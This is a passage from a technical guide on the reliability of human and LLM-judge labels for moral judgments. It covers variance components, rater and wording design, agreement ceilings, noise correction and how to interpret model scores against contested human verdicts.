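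Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know how people in a country would judge that sentence should keep the difference, since users there will read it the same way, but a researcher who wants to conclude that one country values family loyalty more should not keep it. Li and colleagues had a related problem when scoring stories for the moral concern of authority. Their Reddit stories were mostly about family and their Chinese stories were mostly about institutions, so they split authority into two categories.

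### Too few countries, and what a country stands for

As with any facet that has few levels, a handful of countries gives a very uncertain estimate of how much countries vary in overall harshness. With five countries, the 95% interval runs at best from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimated variance, compared with 0.68 to 1.6 times with 42 countries.

The scenario-by-country component is easier to estimate because every scenario provides another comparison between the countries. But adding scenarios only makes the estimate more precise for the countries sampled. A study of the United States, Canada and Britain could use 1,000 scenarios and still miss most of the variation among the world's countries.

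A poor choice of countries can also exaggerate differences. In the three-dilemma study, the United States was among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice one person, while China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern countries. Awad and colleagues point out that earlier studies comparing only the United States with China or Japan may therefore have overestimated the difference between East and West.

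Country is also a rough stand-in for culture. People in one country may speak different languages, practice different religions and follow different local customs, and all of that variation is counted in the rater components. Differences between countries may also reflect circumstances more than values. In the Moral Machine, people from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because they are used to seeing people break such rules without punishment.

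Measuring a specific feature of societies can be more informative than just comparing countries. The three-dilemma study measured relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships. Across 23 countries, its correlation with willingness to sacrifice one person in Switch was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.85. One proposed explanation is that endorsing the sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. The correlation can't establish that this explanation is right, and people might be hiding their views instead of holding different ones.

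Researchers can test such explanations if they record each rater's language, region and religion as well as country. For example, if the scenario-by-country component shrinks when the model includes scenario-by-religion differences, part of what looked like a national difference was religious.

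## Choosing how many raters, scenarios and wordings to collect

A D study uses variance components from a pilot to predict how reliable a planned dataset would be. The examples below all use the same invented components, which add up to 1, so each is also a share of the variance of a single judgment.

| Source | Symbol | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | σ²_s | 0.40 |
| Country | σ²_c | 0.02 |
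| Scenario-by-country | σ²_sc | 0.05 |
| Rater severity | σ²_r | 0.10 |
| Stable personal view | σ²_sr | 0.20 |
| Wording within scenario | σ²_w:s | 0.05 |
| Occasion noise | σ²_e | 0.18 |

The rater components describe differences between people in the same country. Noise includes any reaction to a wording that differs from rater to rater.

### Reliability for ranking scenarios

Suppose a project recruits in one country, has every rater judge every scenario once, and wants to rank the scenarios by how wrong people in that country consider them. Averaging the labels affects each component differently:

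- The country's overall harshness and the raters' average severity move every scenario by the same amount, so they don't affect the ranking.
- The scenario and scenario-by-country components keep their full size. Both are signal here, because the project wants this country's view.
- Using n_w wordings of each scenario divides the wording component by n_w.
- Using n_r raters divides both the personal-view component and the noise by n_r.

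Reliability is therefore

reliability = (σ²_s + σ²_sc) / (σ²_s + σ²_sc + σ²_w:s/n_w + (σ²_sr + σ²_e)/n_r)

With five raters and one wording, this is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05 + 0.38/5) = 0.45/0.576 = 0.78. The table compares other designs.

| Design | Population the labels should represent | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, 1 wording | The raters' country | 0.78 |
| 5 raters, each with a different wording | The raters' country | 0.84 |
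| 15 raters, 1 wording | The raters' country | 0.86 |
| Unlimited raters, 1 wording | The raters' country | 0.90 |
| 15 raters, 3 wordings | The raters' country | 0.91 |
| 15 raters from 1 country, 3 wordings | All countries | 0.81 |
| 15 raters from 3 countries, 3 wordings | All countries | 0.87 |
| A separate group of 5 raters for each scenario, 1 wording | The raters' country | 0.76 |

With one wording, reliability cannot exceed 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 however many raters are added, because the wording component stays at 0.05. Fifteen raters spread over three wordings give a reliability slightly above 0.90. Adding wordings is therefore worthwhile even when their component is small, because the error due to raters soon becomes small too as raters are added.

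The same fifteen raters' labels are less reliable as a measure of what people in all countries think, because the scenario-by-country component then counts as error. Reliability is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05 + 0.042) = 0.81. Taking five raters from each of three countries divides that component by three and raises reliability to 0.87 without more judgments.

If each scenario has its own five raters, differences in the raters' severity also affect the ranking. This adds 0.10/5 = 0.02 to the error and lowers reliability from 0.78 to 0.76. The loss would be larger if raters differed more in severity.

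Asking new people improves the labels more than asking the same people again. Ten raters who each answer once give a reliability of 0.84, while five who each answer twice give 0.81, because repetition reduces noise but not the effect of personal views.

### Reliability of a single label and of an average

A dataset can have low agreement between individual raters and still have reliable averages. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) shows this with WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity of meaning. The reliability of a single rating was 0.59, but the reliability of the 13-rating averages, which researchers use, was 0.95.

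When raters are interchangeable, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the second figure from the first:

reliability of k ratings = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

where R₁ is the reliability of one rating. For WordSim-353, this is 13 × 0.59/(1 + 12 × 0.59) = 0.95. Wong and Paritosh also collected two new sets of 13 ratings for every pair, and the two sets of averages had a reliability of 0.94.

If all the labels share one wording, the formula counts that wording's effect as signal. In the invented example, it would predict a reliability of 0.87 instead of 0.78 for five raters. Similarly, the WordSim replications reused the original instructions, so they don't show how much the averages depend on those instructions.

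Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes. For those, researchers can collect the labels twice with different raters and measure how well the two sets of majority labels agree. They can also simulate the second collection by resampling the ratings they have, which works better when each scenario has many ratings.

Reporting the reliability of both single ratings and averages is especially useful for moral labels, because a reliable average doesn't imply a consensus. If half a population considers an act entirely wrong and half considers it entirely acceptable, a large enough sample will measure the average precisely, even though nobody holds the average view.

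### Reliability for absolute verdicts

A project that labels acts "wrong" or "not wrong" needs to know which side of a cutoff each average falls on. Rater severity then counts as error even if every rater judges every scenario, because a strict group can push every average past the cutoff. With five raters and one wording, severity again adds 0.10/5 = 0.02 to the error, so reliability falls from 0.78 to 0.76. If labels from one country must represent the whole world, the country component also counts as error. The 15-rater, three-wording design then has a reliability of 0.81 for ranking but 0.77 for absolute verdicts.

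The standard error is often more useful here than reliability because it can be compared with a scenario's distance from the cutoff. Suppose single judgments have a standard deviation of 2 points on a seven-point scale. With five raters and one wording, the absolute error variance is 0.146 of the variance of single judgments, so the standard error is 2 × √0.146 = 0.76 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.5 points each way, so an average is clearly on one side of the midpoint of 4 only if it is above 5.5 or below 2.5. With 15 raters and three wordings, these limits narrow to about 4.9 and 3.1.

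In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan makes the same calculation for a science test scored from 0 to 4 with a passing standard of 2. With eight tasks and one rater, a student had to score at least 2.6 for 95% confidence that a pass was correct, and at most 1.4 for the same confidence that a fail was correct. A moral dataset could likewise mark scenarios that score between its two limits as unresolved.

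D-study figures also predict how many labels will be on the wrong side. If the scenarios' universe scores are normally distributed around the cutoff, then

share on the wrong side = arccos(√reliability) / π

where reliability is the figure for absolute verdicts. The result is 16% with five raters and one wording, and still 10% with 15 raters and three wordings, although the second design has a reliability of 0.90. Most of the errors are on scenarios close to the cutoff.

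### Comparing two models

The formulas above describe how precisely the project has measured each scenario, so they don't include the number of scenarios. That number matters when the project uses the labels to decide which of two models is more accurate.

Suppose two models give different yes/no verdicts on 15% of scenarios, and the better one would be right 3 percentage points more often if every label were correct. Whenever their verdicts differ, exactly one of them matches the label, so the standard error of the accuracy gap is about √(0.15/n_s), where n_s is the number of scenarios. This holds however many raters produced the labels. Wrong labels shrink the measured gap because the wrong verdict is counted as correct when the models differ. If a share f of the labels is wrong, the expected gap is 3 × (1 − 2f) points.

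The table uses the invented components to show how many scenarios would make the expected gap 1.96 times its standard error.

| Raters and wordings per scenario | Wrong labels | Expected gap | Scenarios needed | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater, 1 wording | 26% | 1.4 points | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| 5 raters, 1 wording | 16% | 2.0 points | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| 15 raters, 3 wordings | 10% | 2.4 points | 1,000 | 15,000 |

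Using one rater per scenario takes the fewest judgments, even though a quarter of the resulting labels are wrong. Detecting the gap 80% of the time would take about twice as many scenarios in each row. The comparison makes small groups of raters look somewhat better than they are, because it assumes that wrong labels are no more common where the models disagree. Wrong labels and disagreements between models both tend to occur on close cases. The single ratings would also have to come from many different people, or one person's severity would affect the whole test. Labels that are good enough to show which model is better may still be poor training data.

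Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this trade-off with simulations based on real labels. One simulated model answered as the human raters did, and the other mixed in a fixed proportion of random answers. The researchers varied the total number of human labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, then checked when a statistical test could tell the models apart. For three datasets, the table shows the smallest total number of labels that was enough when noise made up 30% of the second model's answer probabilities, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that total.

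| Dataset | Matching the majority answer | Matching the full spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 labels, 1 rater per item | 500 labels, 80 raters per item |
| Offensiveness of comments (D3CODE) | 2,500 labels, 2 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 140 raters per item |

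The best design thus depends on how the project scores the models. For majority answers, many items with one or two raters each worked best, as in the invented example, though 100 raters worked best in a dataset with 12 possible answers. Scores that compare the full spread of opinion worked best with many raters, because one or two people can't show how divided a population is. Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for practitioners, that capturing this spread often takes more than ten raters per item, compared with the usual one to five.

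A budget of 1,000 labels with 140 raters per item covers only seven items, which would be far too few for a moral benchmark. In the simulation, the worse model had the same proportion of random error on every item, so a handful of items was enough to show that it was worse. A real model's errors may be concentrated in a few topics, which seven scenarios could miss. Pandita and colleagues note that they did not test their recommendations on newly collected data.

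Other studies of the trade-off reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated numerical ratings in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* and found that even five to ten per item were too few for many common measures. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how often repeated studies rank systems in the same order. Rating a set of documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. That study had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test the large groups of raters that did well in the simulations.

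The earlier simulations also treated every label as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked which raters judged which items. In the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the number of labels needed to compare majority-vote accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A strict rater affects all 20 comments in a batch, so those 20 labels contain less independent information than labels from 20 people. Having the same raters judge every scenario therefore helps a project rank scenarios, but it can make model comparisons less certain if they depend on absolute verdicts.

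### When a model scores the answers

Many evaluations use a language model, called a judge, to score other models' answers. The judge and its instructions are then facets, like raters and wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated their effects on AILuminate scores. AILuminate tests whether chatbots respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judges scored 141 responses from four chatbots, using five versions of the instructions.

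Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and judges' disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The general effect of the instructions' wording accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how wording affected each judge accounted for 12.4%. Testing several wordings with only one judge would not separate these two effects. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges in general differ, although judge-related components remained the largest group when Messing left out any one of them.

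Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much as the original would cut it by only another 5%. But for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions were the main source of variance, so the best first step was to add questions.

Collecting more data can make a confidence interval more misleading if the data all come from one judge and one set of instructions. Messing showed this with comparisons of chatbot answers. Ordinary 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all the judges and instructions only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for one judge and one set of instructions.

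Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives the limit on what more test items can achieve. With m for the models being tested, i for items and j for judges, the reliability of the models' average scores is

σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mi/n_i + σ²_mj/n_j + σ²_rest/(n_i × n_j))

The component σ²_mj reflects judges' consistent preferences for particular models. For example, a judge that likes how one chatbot hedges its moral advice may favor that chatbot on every scenario. Adding items doesn't reduce this component, so with one judge, reliability can't exceed σ²_m/(σ²_m + σ²_mj), however many items are used.

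Anand measured the limit with about 350,000 scores on a 0–5 scale. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, the limit was 0.80 for six current judges and 0.60 for a panel of nine that also included a weak judge and an outdated one. With 30 questions, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take five judges like the first six or 25 like the larger panel. Reports of reliability therefore have to specify which judges they cover, just as reports on human labels have to specify the population of raters.

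Changing the task reduced the need for more judges. In a matched comparison, using MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the single-judge limit rose to 0.99. But a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so these tests need to show each pair in both orders.

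The equation also gives the smallest difference between two models that a test can detect, about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), where the error variance is everything in the denominator except σ²_m. With one judge from the nine-judge panel and MT-Bench's usual 80 questions, this was 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale. All 17 published improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found were smaller than this, with a median of 0.17 points.

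Using people instead of model judges doesn't remove the problem. In a set of summaries scored by both, people had larger lasting preferences for particular systems, relative to the real differences between systems, than model judges did. The ratio was 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowdworkers, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 for model judges.

Averaging over judges can't remove errors that they share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared nine models' labels with 100 human labels per item on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, because they made the same mistakes on the same items. Anand found that averaging judges reduced their disagreement about as much as the formula predicts. Both results can be true, because variance components measure how judges differ from one another and so don't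 capture mistakes that all of them make. A project that uses model judges therefore needs some human labels as a check.

### Planning the collection

A project can plan its main collection in four steps:

1. **Pilot.** Run a small collection like the first stage of the two-stage project described earlier, before filtering any scenarios by agreement.
2. **Estimate.** Calculate the components and their intervals, using the raw scale for yes/no labels.
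3. **Project.** Decide whether the labels will rank scenarios, give absolute verdicts or compare models, and for which population. Then calculate the error and cost of several designs.
4. **Check sensitivity.** Repeat the projection with other plausible values of the uncertain components.

In the third step, prices can change which design is best. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, recommends finding the most reliable design for each budget, given the separate costs of items and raters. Wordings also cost money. In the invented example, giving each of five raters a different wording is almost as reliable (0.84) as giving 15 raters the same wording (0.86). The five-rater design needs ten fewer judgments per scenario but four more wordings, so it saves money only if writing and checking a wording costs less than collecting two and a half judgments.

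The fourth step matters because pilots estimate some components poorly. Suppose the project's target reliability for ranking scenarios in one country is 0.85 and, based on the pilot, the wording component could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10. The table shows how many raters the project would need if the other components stayed the same.

| Wording component | Raters needed with 1 wording | Raters needed with 3 wordings |
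|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.10 | No number is enough | 9 |

Nine raters, three for each wording, would meet the target in every case. With one wording, the project could hire 13 raters and still miss the target. Using three wordings is therefore safer than running a larger pilot to estimate the component more precisely.

When several components are uncertain, the analyst can generate sets of estimates with a parametric bootstrap, apply the formula to each set, and choose the cheapest design that meets the target in, say, 90% of them. If the choice of design depends heavily on one component, the project should extend the pilot to measure that component better, for example by recruiting in more countries.

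## What agreement ceilings imply for claims of moral accuracy

Human labels contain error, so even a model that predicted people's judgments perfectly would not match the labels perfectly. The agreement ceiling is the highest score such a model could be expected to reach. A model that scores 0.85 has little left to learn from the labels if the ceiling is 0.88, but still makes many avoidable mistakes if the ceiling is 0.99.

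### The ceiling for ratings

Suppose a project tests a model by correlating its ratings with raters' average scores. Each average, X, is the scenario's universe score, U, plus error. A perfect model would output U. If the error is unrelated to U, then

correlation = σ²_U / (σ_U × σ_X) = σ_U / σ_X = √reliability

since reliability is σ²_U/σ²_X. With the invented components from the previous section, five raters and one wording give a reliability of 0.78, so the ceiling is √0.78 = 0.88.

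Researchers often estimate reliability by splitting the raters into two groups and correlating the groups' averages. If two groups of five read the same wording, the correlation is the 0.87 from the previous section, which includes the wording's effect as signal. The ceiling then seems to be √0.87 = 0.93.

Which ceiling is right depends on what the model is supposed to predict. The table shows four possibilities for the same five-rater labels.

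| What a perfect model would predict | Share of label variance | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The average view in all countries, over all wordings | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| The average view in the raters' country, over all wordings | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| The average view in the raters' country, for this wording | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| These five raters' lasting views, for this wording | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A model that reads the same sentence as the raters and reacts to it as they do can score 0.93. A paper that used the 0.88 ceiling would then report that the model reached 105% of the maximum. To test whether a model knows what people think of an act regardless of how it is worded, a project should give the model a paraphrase that the raters did not see. The last row matters when the same people label both the training and test data, because the model can learn their personal views. Using new raters for the test data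 avoids this.

Ceilings can also change how results compare. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, had people rate how strongly properties such as brightness or pleasantness apply to a word, either alone or in a sentence. The correlation between these ratings and the average ratings of four language models was 0.73 for words alone and 0.69 for words in sentences meant to weaken the property. But people's ratings were less reliable in those sentences, so the ceiling fell from 0.92 to 0.86. The models reached 80% of the ceiling for words alone and 81% in the sentences, so there is no sign that context made the task harder for them.

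A correlation at the ceiling still leaves some errors undetected. Rating every act two points too harshly, for example, would not change a model's correlation. A high correlation, such as the 0.95 described earlier, also does not show that a model can rank acts within the good or the bad group.

### The ceiling for yes/no labels

For yes/no labels, the ceiling depends on both how often people disagree and which scenarios they disagree about. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected new labels for 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each of the dataset's five parts. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and any two of them gave the same answer 88.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of the three on 88.3% to 88.9% of items.

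The similar percentages suggest that the models' accuracy can't go any higher. We can check this by considering a model that always gives the population's majority answer. If a share p of people give that answer to an item, two people disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). Across all items, this must average 1 − 0.881 = 0.119. The model matches the label when at least two of the three raters give the population's majority answer, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

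If the disagreement is spread evenly, every item has the same p. Solving 2p(1 − p) = 0.119 gives p = 0.936, and the model would match 98.8% of the labels.

If all the disagreement instead falls on evenly split items, two people disagree about each of those half the time. Such items then make up 0.119/0.5 = 23.8% of the total, and everyone agrees on the other 76.2%. The model can match the label on at most half of the split items, on average, so it would score 0.762 + 0.238/2 = 0.881.

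Every other pattern of disagreement gives a ceiling between these two figures. The best models are therefore between zero and about ten percentage points below the ceiling. The ETHICS team had discarded many of the scenarios on which raters disagreed most, which suggests a higher ceiling. But Machidon and colleagues selected items that require moral judgment, and their Central European raters may disagree on different items than the original raters did.

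Vote distributions could distinguish the two cases with five votes per item, but not with three. For yes/no answers, the share of three-person panels that are unanimous depends only on how often pairs disagree, which is the same in both cases.

| Votes on an item | Disagreement spread evenly | Disagreement only on evenly split items |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters: 3–0 | 82% | 82% |
| Three raters: 2–1 | 18% | 18% |
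| Five raters: 5–0 | 72% | 78% |
| Five raters: 4–1 | 24% | 7% |
| Five raters: 3–2 | 4% | 15% |

Among 500 items, about 18 would split 3–2 if the disagreement were spread evenly, compared with about 74 if it were concentrated. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) makes the same general point, that one agreement score can correspond to very different reliabilities. It proposes simulating annotators to find out what a given level of agreement implies for a project's chosen accuracy measure.

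Machidon and colleagues also report kappas, and the models seem to compare much better with people on kappa than on percentage agreement. Kappa was 0.755 between people but 0.849 to 0.857 between the three models and the majority labels. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives 0.51 for people, which is normal for yes/no answers, but only 0.22 for the models. Two sets of yes/no answers that match 88% of the time can't have a chance agreement below about 0.49, so the models' kappas can't have been calculated from the same labels as their percentages.

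This is probably because the calculation for the models pooled the five tasks, whose answers have different names, such as "morally wrong" and "unreasonable". Having more labels lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa. With a chance agreement of 0.51, the models' kappas would be 0.76 to 0.77, almost the same as the kappa between people.

The differences between the three models are too small to rank them. The highest and lowest scores are about three items apart, and with 500 items each score has a margin of error of almost three percentage points.

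### Why agreement between raters is not a ceiling

A model can agree with raters more often than two raters agree with each other, although many papers treat agreement between two raters as the highest score a model can reach. If 80% of people call an act wrong, two randomly chosen people agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that calls the act wrong agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time.

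Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated raters to test whether agreement between raters limits a model's measured performance. Two raters gave yes/no labels with some randomness, and the researchers trained a model on 1,000 of these labels. On 100 new items, the model's F1 score against the raters averaged 0.67, while the raters scored 0.58 against each other. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems, from six papers, that agreed with raters more than the raters agreed with each other.

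A more realistic version of the simulation varied how severe and how consistent the raters were, whether they used information the model lacked, and whether the model's answers were random. The model did better than the raters in 46 of the 54 combinations. Its advantage was usually larger when one rater was more severe than the other, because the model learned a compromise between them. The raters did better mainly when the model lacked important information or answered randomly.

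In the first simulation, the model tended to score higher when the raters agreed more. Low agreement is therefore a reason to expect a low score, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the score.

### What a score above human agreement means

A model that agrees with the consensus more often than a typical person does is better than that person at predicting the consensus. It may not have better moral judgment, because averaging people's answers produces the same advantage. The table reuses the invented components and assumes that everyone reads the same wording.

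| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.57 |
| One rater with the average of four others | 0.69 |
| The average of five raters with the average of five others | 0.87 |
| A perfect model of reactions to this wording with the average of five raters | 0.93 |

A model that scored 0.80 would do better than the typical rater but worse than the combined judgment of five additional raters. If a paper compares the model only with the agreement between two raters, which is 0.57, the model will look superhuman.

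Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report two human baselines for a similar rating task, a typical rater's correlation with the average of all the others and the square root of reliability. Moral benchmarks could report both, since the gap between them shows how far a model can exceed a typical rater before it reaches the limit set by the labels' reliability.

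A model's measured agreement can depend heavily on whether it is compared with individual people or with their majority label. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model scored the same 168 images. The model's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the average of 0.53 between people. Its kappa with the majority of the four was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two people. The model's answers were the same in both comparisons, but the majority label contains less individual noise.

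In moral datasets, a person with a sincere minority view scores low against the majority. Someone who objects to eating meat may disagree with most raters on every scenario about food without having misunderstood any of them. Calling that person less accurate than a model makes sense only if "accurate" means good at predicting the majority.

A score above the ceiling calls for investigation. The model's training data may have included the test labels or other labels from the same raters, or the wording of the items may have affected the model and the raters in the same way. The ceiling estimate may also be too low, or the score may be due to chance.

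### Estimating the best possible score from votes

Scruples, the collection of Reddit anecdotes, comes with an estimate of the ceiling based on each story's votes. Lourie and colleagues imagined an "oracle" that knows what share of the community would choose each verdict but not which votes happened to end up in the dataset. They estimated the oracle's score in three steps:

1. Fit a distribution that describes how the true shares vary from story to story.
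2. Combine it with each story's votes to find which true shares are plausible for that story.
3. Average the oracle's score over those plausible shares.

Suppose that six of eight voters blame the poster, and that before the vote, every possible share of the community blaming the poster was equally plausible. The best estimate of the true share is then 70%, slightly below the 75% observed. There is a 9% chance that most of the community would not blame the poster, in which case the oracle's answer would differ from the label. The oracle's expected accuracy on this story is therefore 91%.

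The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. The last row shows the better of two versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

| | Anecdotes, five possible verdicts | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated best possible score | 0.707 | 0.846 |
| Human score | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| RoBERTa | 0.305 | 0.783 |

On the anecdotes, the human score of 0.490 is far below the estimated ceiling, so a developer who treated it as the limit would have stopped improving their model much too early. On the pairs of actions, the human score is close to the estimated ceiling.

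In simulations where the true answer was known, the estimate was usually within about 1% of it. The largest error was 3.1%, for F1 scores with three votes per example. But the method treats votes as independent draws from a community. Forum readers can see comments before they vote, so a story's votes may be more unanimous than the same people's private opinions. The resulting ceiling would be too high for a model meant to predict those opinions.

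### Correcting for rater noise

The oracle treats a careless vote and a considered minority view the same way. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a method to separate the two in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They defined a person's "primary label" as the answer that person would give most often if asked the same question many times without remembering earlier answers. A model's score then depends on how many people's primary labels it matches.

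The method uses repeated judgments. If a rater departs from their primary label with probability f, two of their answers differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

For a yes/no question, the share of people whose primary label is the minority answer is then

adjusted share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

with negative results set to zero. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 30% of raters call an act acceptable and that raters contradict themselves 18% of the time. Then f is 0.10 and the adjusted share is 0.20/0.80 = 25%. A model that answers "wrong" matches 70% of the recorded labels but 75% of people's settled views. If only 10% had called the act acceptable, the adjusted share would be zero, and all the apparent disagreement would be noise.

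Few datasets contain many repeats of the same item, so Gordon and colleagues pooled items with similar levels of disagreement. For datasets with no repeats, they used a method from recommender systems to predict each rater's answers from those of similar raters, and treated the prediction errors as noise. This method is much less certain. In a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, repeats gave an average estimate of 0.122 for f. The recommender method gave 0.163 when tested on the data used to fit it and 0.222 on new data. For an observed minority of 30%, these three estimates give adjusted shares of 24%, 20% and 14%. Even a few planned repeats are therefore worth collecting.

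On the toxicity data, published models had reached an ROC AUC of 0.95, meaning that they gave a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. Gordon and colleagues scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. It would get a perfect 1.00 on the standard test, but it reached only 0.73 against individuals' primary labels.

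The lower figure reflects lasting disagreement between people, so no single answer can satisfy everyone. It doesn't mean that the published models made more mistakes than people thought. A company that removes comments needs to know this, because users who disagree with the majority will see many of its decisions as errors. They would also see many errors in a chatbot that gives everyone the same moral verdict.

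### Scores on contested dilemmas

An overall score can hide how a model handles the dilemmas that divide people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with Reddit users on 1,618 dilemmas, using 51,776 human judgments. The researchers asked each model about each dilemma once for every human judgment of it, then compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. If 60% of people and 90% of the model's answers called an act acceptable, the gap was 0.30.

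The gap averaged 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Pooling answers from several companies' models reduced it to 0.22. All the gaps grew as human consensus fell. For dilemmas that split people almost evenly, the gap reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the pool.

Some of this gap is unavoidable because both shares come from limited samples. The dataset averages 32 answers per dilemma from people and 32 from the model. With samples of that size, even a perfect model would have an average gap of about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma and 0.04 on one with 95% agreement. The observed gaps on divided dilemmas are far larger.

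But the gap can grow on difficult dilemmas even if models don't choose worse answers. A model that always gave the majority answer would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.50 when they split evenly. On an even split, both answers are equally popular, so the large gap only shows that the model's answers don't reflect the division. Russo and colleagues found that models often gave the same answer almost every time on such dilemmas, usually "acceptable". Someone who asked for advice and got that answer would not learn that half of the people who read the story disagreed.

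To make the test harder to pass by recall, Russo and colleagues used recent posts, had a model rewrite them, and kept only the 7.2% that the model never recognized as coming from the forum. The remaining posts may not be typical. The models also read rewritten stories while the voters had read the originals, so some of the gap may come from the wording. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

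### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can match people's verdicts while giving different reasons. Machidon and colleagues had people and models choose reasons from a list for three of the five tasks. In the first two rows below, respondents could choose several moral principles, and the figure is the number of principles both chose divided by the number that at least one chose. In the last two rows, the figure is the share of matching answers.

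| Reason given | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Machidon and colleagues emphasize that models share more reasons with each other than with people. But people also chose different reasons from one another, and the overlap between a person and a model was only 0.03 to 0.10 lower than between two people. Expecting a model to match a particular person's reasons would therefore hold it to a standard that other people don't meet.

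The overall pattern of reasons is stronger evidence that people and models differ. When judging excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of answers), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). In one item, someone avoids paying a toll with the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three raters and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the raters marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The models also invoked promise-keeping less often than people did.

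These differences could matter in new cases. A model that reacts to the stolen car might reject a good excuse because the story also mentions a crime. But Machidon and colleagues did not test this, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict. With only five raters, the human pattern could also reflect how a few people understood "irrelevant".

Russo and colleagues found a related difference in free-text explanations. The ten most common values in the models' explanations made up 81.6% of all value mentions, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common in people's explanations. The models' explanations thus contained a narrower range of reasons, although nine of the ten most common values were the same for both.

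### Opinion and moral truth

Labels record raters' opinions, so a score at the ceiling shows that a model predicts those opinions as well as the labels allow. Reliability and ceiling calculations cannot show whether the raters are right. If most raters approved of hitting children, a model that predicted the majority view perfectly would label it acceptable.

The dispute over what such scores mean began well before today's models. Delphi's reported accuracy from 2021 is now mainly of historical interest, because people now need to evaluate later general-purpose models instead. But researchers still score models against reference answers. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models and found that 52 used a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' or experts' answers. Only ten assessed whether verdicts were reasonable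 regardless of whether they matched a reference answer.

Snoswell and colleagues cite an argument by Talat and colleagues that scoring models against crowdworkers' judgments is illegitimate because the workers don't represent everyone the models affect. Recruiting a more representative group of workers could answer part of this objection.

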